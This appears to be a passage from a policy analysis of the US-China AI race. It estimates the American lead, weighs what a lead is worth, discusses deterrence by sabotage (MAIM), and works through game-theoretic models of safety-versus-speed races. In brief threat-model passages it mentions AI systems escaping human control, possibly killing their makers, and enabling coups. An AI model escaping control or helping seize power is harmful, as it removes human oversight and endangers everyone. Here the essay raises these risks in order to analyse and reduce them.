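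### Where China leads

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers are competing on other kinds of progress as well as the ability of their best models, partly because of constraints on the industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities. National comparisons support this view. Some of the figures below come from Stanford's AI Index, as reported by ciw.news and by Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026).

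| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI compute since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| AI revenue of leading developers | OpenAI and Anthropic: 100 | six leading firms: about 10 | Epoch AI |
| Notable AI models | 50 | 30 | Caixin Global |
| Electricity generating capacity added since 2020 | about 200 gigawatts | nearly 2,000 gigawatts | Freedom Frequency |
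| Nuclear plants under construction | 0 | 39 | Freedom Frequency |
| Share of industrial robots installed in 2024 | part of the other 46% | 54% | ciw.news |
| People optimistic about AI | less than 42% | 84% | Freedom Frequency |

China's largest advantage is electricity, which data centers need in enormous amounts. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) argues that China's construction of power plants could help it narrow the gap. So far, chips have limited China more than electricity has. Horinger may have as much as 286 megawatts for its AI computers, but Huawei's chips do less work with each unit of power than Nvidia's. Cheap electricity would matter much more if China could buy or make enough good chips. Electricity may also become a limit in the United States if power plants and grid connections can't keep up with new data centers.

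The revenue gap is large, though Chinese companies are growing quickly from a low base. Zhipu's revenue was $105 million in 2025 and has doubled every year since 2022, according to CAISI. NDTV's *Chinese AI innovations like Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max* reports that Moonshot's sales were running at about $300 million a year in June 2026, up from roughly $200 million in April. Revenue affects the pace of research because it pays for compute and staff. American developers can also draw on richer investors, who put $285.9 billion of private money into American AI, according to Caixin Global's report on the Stanford figures.

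Neither country clearly leads in talent. Wang thinks China has more AI researchers, but many of the best move to the United States for higher pay, more compute and the chance to work with other strong researchers. China publishes more AI research, including 812 papers on responsible AI in 2025, compared with 394 from the United States. But paper counts are a poor measure of frontier research, since the leading companies keep many of their methods secret.

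Chinese developers also do well on price. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests. K3 cost 40% less than Opus 4.8 and outranked it on Arena's text leaderboard. A business choosing a model for routine work may care more about price than about a lead of several months on the hardest tasks.

A country also has to put its models to use. ChinaTechNews argues that American businesses are adopting AI more slowly than Chinese ones, and lists this as one of the main threats to the American lead. The robot figures also suggest faster Chinese adoption in manufacturing, though many industrial robots use little or no advanced AI. Public optimism may make adoption easier but doesn't measure it. China could therefore gain more than the United States from AI in factories while still training weaker models.

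Wang once thought these strengths would let China win in the long run if it could solve its shortage of compute. By November 2026, Wang had become more doubtful because the compute gap was still widening and China's economy was weak. For the argument about slowing down, compute and the ability of the best models matter most because they directly affect how soon each country could build a more dangerous system. Electricity and robots matter more to who benefits from AI afterwards.

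### Has the lead grown or shrunk?

As a percentage of test scores, the American lead has shrunk a great deal since 2023. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence's measure of the gap averaged 10% to 15% in the year before it fell to 6%. In October, the state newspaper China Daily gave a figure of about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) and called it the lowest on record.

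Measured in months, the US lead has grown and shrunk without a clear long-term trend. In July 2025, Alibaba's best Qwen model scored 145 on Epoch's index, only two points below xAI's Grok 4. DeepSeek-V3.2 also scored about 145 that December, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had by then reached 154. CAISI had also found in November that the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, "still lags behind leading U.S. models". The estimated lag then narrowed from about eight months for DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 to six for GLM-5.2 in June and perhaps five for K3 in July. These estimates use somewhat different methods, so the narrowing may be smaller than it appears.

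Since July the lead has probably grown again. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes it as growing from between three and six months to nine months as Washington and American companies cut China off from chips, rented compute and distillation. But restrictions announced in November can hardly have changed models released that month, so the nine-month figure is partly a forecast.

There is better evidence of faster American progress. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored about 160 on Epoch's index in June, and Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on November 9. The frontier had been taking a year to gain those 14 points. To be only seven months behind on November 9, a Chinese model would have needed to match April's Mythos Preview, which scaling01 estimates at about 161. K3 had scored about 156 in July. Zhipu and Alibaba have both released newer models since, but in July scaling01 forecast that Chinese models would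 not reach 161 until March 2027, or late December if Moonshot or Zhipu kept to its own faster trend. On that forecast, the lead would then be between about eight and a half and 11 months.

AI-assisted research, which favors the companies with the most compute, may be one reason for the jump. But Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable 5.2's score is a single data point. Larger models, or the release of models that American companies had been holding back, could also explain the jump. It is reasonable to suspect that AI-assisted research is beginning to widen the lead, but the public scores do not yet prove it.

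A lead of the same length also means a larger gap in capability than it used to. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, improve by about 8 points on Epoch's index in seven months, compared with 3.5 points for other models.

The most defensible estimate of the American lead in released models for December 2026 is four to nine months, with seven as the best single estimate. Four months fits the most favorable reading of K3 by Epoch's method, and nine fits the latest estimates from November. The lead could exceed nine months if the strongest unreleased American models are well ahead of the public ones.

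## What is a lead worth?

How much a country loses by slowing down depends on what its lead is worth. A seven-month lead could matter very little, or it could determine the balance of power for decades, and people disagree about which is more likely even when they agree on the lead's length.

### Races with and without a finish line

*AI Race*, a guest article by Prasad and Welch for ChinaTalk, distinguishes between definite and indefinite races. In a definite race, such as a marathon, the first to cross the finish line wins for good, and it doesn't matter who was ahead halfway. An indefinite race has no finish line. Competitors can catch up, but they are in danger while they are behind. The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War was indefinite. After Britain unveiled the battleship HMS Dreadnought in 1906, each country could respond to the other's new ships by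 building more, and Germany feared attack whenever its fleet was weaker.

How much a slowdown hurts the leader depends on whether the race has a finish line. In an earlier example, a leader that ran at half speed for a year cut its lead from eight months to two. If there is a finish line and the leader still crosses it first, losing those six months does it no harm. It could give up nearly all of its lead if it knew how long the lead was and where the line was, though in practice it would know neither. If there is no finish line, the leader is worse off as soon as its lead shrinks, but it can regain the lost ground later.

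Prasad and Welch think the AI race has no definite end, and conclude that the United States must stay ahead of China throughout. The most dramatic claims about AI are based on the opposite assumption, that the race has a finish line and whoever crosses it first stays ahead permanently.

### How a few months might be decisive

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for an advantage in technology and other resources great enough to allow "complete world domination". In an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz notes that supporters of racing rarely use the term but mean much the same thing. Aschenbrenner, for instance, wrote of "decisive economic and military advantage".

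The argument that a short lead matters relies on recursive self-improvement. A country whose models can do AI research without human help can run huge numbers of copies of them to develop better ones. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Aschenbrenner thought a lead of "mere months" could then be decisive, because a few months might separate AI at roughly human level from AI far above it.

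*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) says that if only one country had such a system, its AI scientists and engineers could design missile defenses, drones and cyberweapons faster than any rival could counter them, and that this pace of invention would matter more than any single weapon. Nuclear weapons might not protect the rival either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts fear AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or enable a missile defense that lets nothing through.

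A lead could be valuable without any of this. Amodei fears that China could use one to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In cybersecurity, the country whose models find a software flaw first can repair its own systems and break into others, at least until the rival's models find the same flaw. A leader can also trade access to its AI for influence over other countries' rules and values. By Mateusz's account, Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposes that a coalition of democracies share the benefits of powerful AI with countries that support its strategy. That offer is attractive only while those countries can't get equally good AI from China.

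If a decisive advantage is possible, relative speed matters a great deal, and high absolute speed may seem acceptable if staying in front requires it. But not every month of lead is equally valuable. The leader needs enough time to exploit its advantage, and it could use any time beyond that to work on safety.

### Is seven months enough?

If self-improvement takes a year to produce superintelligence, and the follower is seven months behind at every stage, the leader has superintelligence to itself for seven months. In that time it must either stop the follower's program or mass-produce weapons from its new designs and be confident that they work.

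Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that a decisive advantage requires a substantial lead, which is hard to gain when a rival is only slightly behind. Wildeford and Delaney express similar doubts in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country that fully automated its research could leap so far forward that we could infer little from a gap of a few months beforehand. They may be right if the follower can't repeat the leader's path, perhaps for lack of compute. If it can, it makes its own leap seven months later.

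The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence would let one nuclear power conquer another. His paper, in the RAND research organization's volume *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), considers how AI might neutralize a rival's nuclear deterrent. If AI could hack the systems that control nuclear weapons, the rival could disconnect them from outside networks. If AI made missile defense perfect, the rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country, as traffickers smuggle drugs. A surprise strike on all of a rival's weapons would need an enormous number of things to go right the first time, against an opponent that could use decoys and randomize its moves. Invading a country that could still destroy a few of the attacker's cities would remain very dangerous.

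Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders. But he compares such arguments to Calvinball, the comic-strip game in which players invent the rules as they go. If people can assume that AI has any power physics allows, they can defeat any defense on paper. A government planning to disarm a nuclear rival would need near certainty of success, which it can't get from an AI model's test scores.

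Superior power has often failed to produce control. Mateusz cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents but didn't get the outcome it wanted. A lead that isn't decisive could still improve a country's bargaining position or its chances in a conventional war. Relative speed is therefore worth something, but not enough to justify what Fearon calls "intensive arms racing". He is more worried that AI will help small groups make biological and chemical weapons, a danger that depends mostly on absolute speed.

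### Spreading the technology

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University whose work Prasad and Welch cite, argues that great powers rise by harnessing general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that are useful in almost every industry. According to his diffusion theory, spreading a technology through the economy matters more than inventing it. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States became the leading industrial power by spreading machine tools, and the skills to use them, across many industries.

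Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society takes a similar view in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. The host, James Lindsay, said that nobody really won the electricity race. Graylin called a lead of a week or two on a benchmark "almost meaningless", and said it could cost ten or even a hundred times as much as following a few weeks or months later. He said China's AI Plus plan aims to get AI into 70% of industry within four or five years and 90% within nine or ten. He also argued that intelligence alone doesn't produce discoveries, because researchers have to run experiments, which take time. The need for experiments probably limits new weapons and medicines more than software, which AI can write and test by itself.

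*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) points out that turning a higher test score into a fleet of drones requires someone to find the minerals, build the factories, train the units and move the equipment to the battlefield. Bauschard would ask whether a lead works outside a benchmark, can defeat the other side's countermeasures, and will outlast the next model release. A Chinese system that could attack American infrastructure undetected would pass such a test, whatever the leaderboards showed. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) suggest that the US military might also need to change important parts of how it operates before it can exploit AI.

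Prasad and Welch use the Second World War to argue for keeping the lead. Germany and Japan began with better forces, but the Allies had larger economies and outproduced them. Prasad and Welch expect AI to enlarge the economy of whichever country has the best AI. The example supports Ding's argument at least as well. American car factories could switch to making tanks and planes because the country already had an advanced industrial base, and today China installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots. An editor's note in the same article adds that navies before 1914 competed over battleships and underinvested in submarines, which shows that countries can race hard on the wrong measure.

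Imitation reduces the value of a lead further. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. In the RAND volume, Miles Brundage judges that the leading AI companies are far from ready to stop a capable state from stealing their technology, although the state would still need compute to run a stolen model.

If diffusion matters most, relative speed should be measured by how fast each country adopts AI. Slowing frontier research by a few months would then do little harm, because most businesses have yet to make good use of the models they can already buy. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) also treats safety as part of the competition, counting a country's gains from AI minus its losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. RAND, which published the paper, says that a country that loses the early race could pull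 ahead later if it handles such losses better.

History may be a poor guide here, however, because AI that does the work of engineers might speed up its own adoption in a way that electricity couldn't. A lead at the frontier could then become a lead in adoption much sooner than it did with earlier technologies.

### A prize nobody controls

Rendall and colleagues distinguish three dangers in an AI race: a rival may overtake the country that started it, the race may cause a war, or people may lose control of the AI. Earlier arms races carried the first two dangers, but the third is new. If people lose control of a system, being first to build it is no advantage. The physicist Max Tegmark therefore calls this a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either one finishes.

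Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control, yet imagining the same systems as obedient weapons when he discusses China. This is a little unfair, because Amodei considers both possibilities. He argues that Chinese projects would risk the misalignment that American companies are working to prevent, and that if the Chinese avoided it, they could dominate democracies militarily.

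On that reasoning, a lead is valuable because it lets the more careful country arrive first. Its value depends on the leader staying careful, which Brundage gives reasons to doubt. He notes that the published policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allow the company to relax its safeguards if competitors do. He also observes that companies now often give outside testers days or weeks with a new model, whereas they sometimes used to hold models back for many months. A country that races to preserve every month of its lead may have no time left for the precautions that made the lead valuable. For anyone mainly afraid of losing control of AI, absolute speed matters most, and a lead is useful chiefly because it gives the leader time to work on safety.

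### The closing window

A rival will act on what it believes a lead is worth, whatever the lead's real value. Robert Jervis, a scholar of international relations, described the underlying problem, the security dilemma, in 1978. One state takes steps to protect itself, and other states, which can't tell whether those steps are defensive, assume the worst and arm in response. Everyone can end up less safe, even if nobody wanted a fight. AI makes this worse because outsiders can't assess a company's unreleased models as easily as they can count missiles.

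The danger is greatest when one side expects its position to get worse. Prasad and Welch borrow the historian Nick Mulder's phrase "temporal claustrophobia" for this pressure to act now or never. Mulder's examples include Chinese Nationalists who preferred to fight Japan in 1937 because Japan was growing stronger every year, and Japanese leaders who saw a brief opportunity to attack the United States in 1941.

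Prasad and Welch argue that the United States should increase its lead in AI, because they fear that Xi might move against Taiwan if China caught up but didn't expect to stay level. Bauschard, citing a March 2025 FP Analytics report, argues nearly the opposite, that an overwhelming American lead could prompt China to act. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to AGI, it might attack Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

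In both warnings, China acts because it expects to be weaker later. The danger therefore comes more from relative speed, meaning how fast China expects the gap to grow, than from the size of the lead. A lead that stays the same number of months gives China less reason to hurry, unless recursive self-improvement keeps increasing the progress made in each month.

The newsletter Import AI summarizes a RAND study of preventive attack as finding that the AI race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Warning officials about superintelligence could therefore increase the risk of war. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty may strengthen the pressure to attack, or may discourage leaders from taking a great risk over a danger they can't measure.

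Sarah Kreps, whose paper opens the RAND volume, thinks the murky period before AGI is the most dangerous one. She would therefore shorten it by raising absolute speed, while giving governments enough information to follow each other's progress. Brundage considers the speed itself dangerous because it tempts companies and countries to cut corners. Without openness between governments, Kreps's plan would only make the race faster, and a government that fears theft or sabotage has good reasons to hide its progress.

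### Threatening to sabotage the leader

In 2021, a commission chaired by Schmidt told Washington to win the competition with China. Four years later, *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he co-wrote, predicted that either country would sabotage the other's project if it seemed close to achieving dominance through superintelligence, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by missile. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is feasible because frontier data centers are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and because many AI companies have weak security. If each country knows that the other can sabotage its project, neither has much to gain from racing for dominance.

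*Superintelligence Strategy* calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, governments threaten to stop a rival's project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of revenge after an attack. To avoid starting a war by accident, MAIM's supporters want governments to discuss which projects would provoke sabotage, agree on steps of escalation, and let each other verify what their data centers are doing. The clearest red line they propose is AI research that runs with no human involvement.

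Critics doubt that either country could see enough of the other's progress for MAIM to work. Jason Ross Arnold writes in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that governments can watch chips and data centers but may miss a new algorithm, and that DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials from two American administrations. The United States might also see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, and attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but MAIM depends on seeing the rival's progress, so poor visibility harms it more than it harms a policy without that requirement.

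Another objection is that the threat may not deter anyone. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) points out that a country that stops its program voluntarily loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged, so it may as well continue. David Abecassis argues that automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put that transition at months to years, and that even a threat that fails to stop a project would make it slower and more expensive.

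*Against racing to AGI* also expects deterrence to slow AI development without stopping it permanently, and warns of instability if companies become so secure against hacking that only missiles could stop them. Credible threats from both sides would reduce absolute speed near the red line and limit how far either country could safely pull ahead. An American lead would be useful until China felt compelled to act, when it would become a liability.

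Some RAND researchers prefer to avoid such threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and reassurance, along with greater resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that belief in a lasting first-mover advantage is itself driving a dangerous race. Their plan aims to let the United States survive coming second for a while, rather than to win the race or slow it down. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter its adversaries' AI-enabled weapons.

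## What do formal models of technology races show?

How cautious a leading country can be without losing its lead depends on how its rival responds. Researchers can analyze this with game theory, the mathematical study of choices that affect one another. In most models of AI races, they look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own. The models' numbers are illustrative and don't estimate the real chance of disaster. But the models can show what would make a leader more careful, and what someone has to assume for "if we slow down, China will overtake us" to be a good reason to race.

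### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced a model that many later ones extend. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

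A team's payoff is:

- 1 if it wins and its AI is safe
- 1 − e if another team wins and that team's AI is safe
- 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it

The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In a race between two teams that know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The follower can win only by dropping its own safety just below s − Δ, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e). The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s × (1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. If the leader chose a higher s, the follower would gain by reducing its safety enough to win, while a lower s would add risk without benefiting the leader. In equilibrium the leader's safety is therefore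 Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e.

Suppose full precautions would delay a team by ten months, enmity is 0.8, and the leader is four months ahead. Then Δ is 0.4 and the leader's safety is 0.5, so its precautions take five months and it runs a 50% risk of disaster. The follower could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.1, which would make winning worth just under 0.1 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the follower gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose a safety of 0.6 instead, the follower could win with a safety of just under 0.2, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.12. The follower would then overtake, and the risk of disaster would be about 80%.

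The table gives the risk of disaster for other leads, still assuming that full precautions cost ten months.

| Lead | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.8 | Enmity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 80% | 75% | 50% |
| 4 months | 60% | 50% | 0% |
| 8 months | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The number of months the leader can spend on safety equals its lead in months divided by the enmity. At an enmity of 1, it can spend its whole lead, as in the simple time budget that Amodei described in 2025. At lower enmity it can spend more, because the follower also takes some precautions. In the example above, the leader spends five months on safety and the follower spends one. The result also depends on how long full safety takes, which nobody knows. If it took 20 months instead of ten, the same four-month lead would leave a 75% risk.

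### More teams, more enmity, more information

Armstrong and colleagues also model the race before anyone knows how large the lead will be. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, ability matters more than cutting corners. The next table applies their formulas with µ = 2, so the best team's lead in capability could be up to twice what a team gains from dropping every precaution.

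| Risk of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity raises the risk because a team that dreads a rival's victory will accept more danger to prevent it. Extra teams usually raise it too, because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, and because the leader's nearest rival is likely to be closer. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat many opponents than one.

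Giving teams more information can raise or lower the risk. A team that knows nothing can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. If it knows it is weak, it has a reason to cut them, and two teams that know they are close each have a reason to take fewer precautions than the other. Yet when enmity and µ are both low, open information can be safer than private information. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 67% if each team knows both teams' capabilities and 78% if it knows only its own.

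### When a lead makes things worse

In this model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck through a parameter m, called decisiveness. If two countries have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability e^(m·k₁) ÷ (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)), where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A country whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 65% of the time when m is 6 and about 88% of the time when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

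More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because competitors will give up a lot of safety for a small gain in speed. Emery-Xu and colleagues find this pattern in the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. Once the estimates narrowed and success looked likely, the American government spent heavily and went ahead with the first test, although some of its scientists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

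Decisiveness (m) also changes the effect of information. In the main example, knowing the rival's capability makes the race riskier only when m is above 6. Below that, it makes the race safer, mostly because a follower that learns it is far behind stops gambling. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. When Washington learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have prevented that rush. But information sped up the race in 1957, when the Soviet satellite Sputnik publicly showed that the two countries were close and the United States responded by moving faster.

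Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to fit the model, so the cases illustrate it but don't test it. Still, published estimates that both governments can read put the American lead in AI at only a few months, and small, well-known gaps are the dangerous kind if the race is decisive.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a race in which each country can, in every period, deploy a risky technology at once or wait until it understands the technology better. If enmity is moderate, or the follower's technology is too weak to give it much chance of winning, the follower waits, and a clear gap is safer than a tie. If enmity is high and the follower has a reasonable chance of winning with inferior technology, it deploys despite the danger, and the risk falls if it catches up.

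In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, a larger lead always makes the race safer. The results differ because Stafford and colleagues let a country win while it is still behind. If they are right, widening the American lead could make China less careful, at least until the lead was so large that China saw no point in gambling. They think reducing enmity may be better than having other countries help a follower catch up, because more enmity never lowers the risk.

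In their model, safety research can also make a race more dangerous. In one example with low enmity, two unequal rivals both hold back if deploying their most powerful technology carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. Below about 17%, both deploy it. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% therefore raises the overall chance of disaster, because both countries now deploy technology they would otherwise have held back. Once both are deploying, any further safety improvement reduces the overall risk.

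### Two games with the same choices

The objection that China would overtake a cautious United States usually assumes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. In a stag hunt, by contrast, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows how one game can turn into the other. Two countries choose whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A country that pauses takes every precaution and develops more slowly, but may still get there first. If a country that raced wins, there is a 15% chance of losing control. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If control is lost, both countries lose C.

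The tables below apply their formulas to two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all race (W = 1), with their technological uncertainty set at 0.1. Each cell gives the American payoff and then the Chinese one. When losing control is only as bad as winning is good (C = 1), the game is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.06, 0.57 |
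| **United States races** | 0.57, 0.06 | 0.28, 0.28 |

When losing control is four times as bad as winning is good (C = 4), the game is a stag hunt:

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.31, 0.20 |
| **United States races** | 0.20, −0.31 | −0.18, −0.18 |

With these settings, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when C is below about 1.6 and in a stag hunt when C is between about 1.6 and 8.9. Above about 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced. In the stag hunt shown here, a country should expect to do better by pausing if it sees at least a 31% chance that its rival will pause too.

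If the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, the race becomes a stag hunt at a C of about 0.8, so anyone who doubts that a short lead would be decisive has less reason to see the race as a prisoner's dilemma. A lower risk raises that threshold to about 2.9, if racing carries a 5% risk instead of 15% and gains correspondingly less speed.

A lead gives the two countries different incentives to pause. Suppose the leader would have an 88% chance of winning if both made the same choice. The leader then prefers to pause once C passes about 1.4, whatever the follower does. The follower keeps racing against a paused leader until C reaches about 3.6, because taking that risk gives it the best chance of winning. On these assumptions, China would have to fear losing control considerably more than the United States does before it also chose to pause.

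*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a bleaker result, in which the race is a prisoner's dilemma. It defines a country's security as its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the strength of the rivalry, so a country that pauses while its rival races always loses security. This result follows from leaving the risk of disaster out of the formula. A government that worries about absolute speed as well as relative speed may not face a prisoner's dilemma.

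### A race that defeats its purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two premises from people who favor a race to superintelligence: that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They give three arguments that the same premises make racing self-defeating.

One danger of a race is war, because a rival that expects permanent inferiority may attack first. A rival that didn't understand the stakes would have no reason to attack, but it would have no reason to race either. The leader couldn't avoid an attack by working in secret, because the project would be too large to hide. The rival might hold back if it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the leader had no time for safety. Security that prevents the rival from keeping up by stealing the technology also gives it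 more reason to attack.

The premises also make losing control more likely and more serious. A decisive advantage probably requires AI to improve very fast, which leaves little time to develop ways of controlling it. And a system that could defeat every army could also kill its makers if it escaped. Even if the makers kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so a project meant to defend democracy could make a coup much easier.

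Katzke and Futerman conclude that the US and China are in a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0 (their printed table swaps these two payoffs, but their argument only works with them in this order). Holding back is then the better choice if the other country is more than one-in-nine likely to hold back too. They infer that an agreement could work even if checks on compliance were far from perfect.

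The one-in-nine figure comes from made-up numbers, so the argument depends on mutual restraint being much better than a race. It also supports stopping together far more than stopping alone. The paper concedes this in another example, in which the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise. A government that puts its own survival first would build it. The argument is strongest against people who believe superintelligence would give its builder a decisive advantage. Someone who wants a lead for ordinary economic or military reasons doesn't accept that premise, and faces smaller risks as well as smaller gains.

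### When rivals can respond to each other

In most of these models, each side chooses once, but real companies and governments can watch their rivals and change course. Two papers from 2026 study this, using companies as the players.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, assume that disaster strikes when AI crosses some unknown threshold, and that companies can stop before they reach it. If the companies can observe each other clearly and each knows the other is rational, racing forever is never an equilibrium. If monitoring is very noisy, news that one company has stopped arrives too late for the other to respond, and racing forever can be an equilibrium. If the companies seriously doubt that their rival is rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

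Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let each company choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, while knowledge of safety advances at a fixed speed, g. There is a risk of disaster only while the best AI is ahead of that knowledge. A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. They summarize the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard, and find three cases:

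- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies can't sustain pacing.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so the result depends on what each company expects of the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing still is.

With α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing at half of AI's top speed, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at nine-tenths of AI's top speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because pacing then requires giving up less speed.

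This form of pacing doesn't preserve a lead. The follower races until it has caught up, and then both advance only as fast as safety does. A leader accepts this because it expects the follower to slow down once they are level. In one example, a leader that slows but ends up in a race anyway gets a payoff of 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing from the start. If safety is too far behind, the leader keeps racing and keeps its lead. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China. If so, the two countries might slow down together out of self-interest alone, but the United States would probably lose its lead in the process. Keeping the lead would require something more, such as an agreement.

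Secrecy makes pacing harder. A company that reveals its models only after a delay of L can race undetected for that long and gain a lead of L × (1 − g), where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of AI's top speed. If safety advanced at half the top speed, six weeks of secret racing, about as long as Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview to itself, would give a company a lead equal to three weeks of progress at full speed. A long enough delay can make pacing fail when the danger is moderate, but when the danger is high enough, pacing can hold however long the delay.

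Experiments give some support to the worry about followers. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and players also responded to what their opponent had just done. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game of this type, devised by Domingos and Han, that lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. A company that chooses unsafe development earns more in that round but raises its chance of losing everything at the end. Only that company bears the risk, so this kind of game doesn't test how people behave when a disaster would harm both sides.

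### How well do the models fit the United States and China?

Most of the models have two players, but each country has several leading AI companies. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader's safety depends on the gap to its nearest rival, and an American company's nearest rival is often another American company. Suppose the two best American companies are one month apart and seven months ahead of China, full precautions would delay a company by ten months, and enmity is 0.8. A seven-month lead then allows a safety level of 0.875, while a one-month lead allows only 0.125. Enmity between two American companies may be lower than between two countries, but even at 0.4, a one-month lead allows a safety level of only 0.25.

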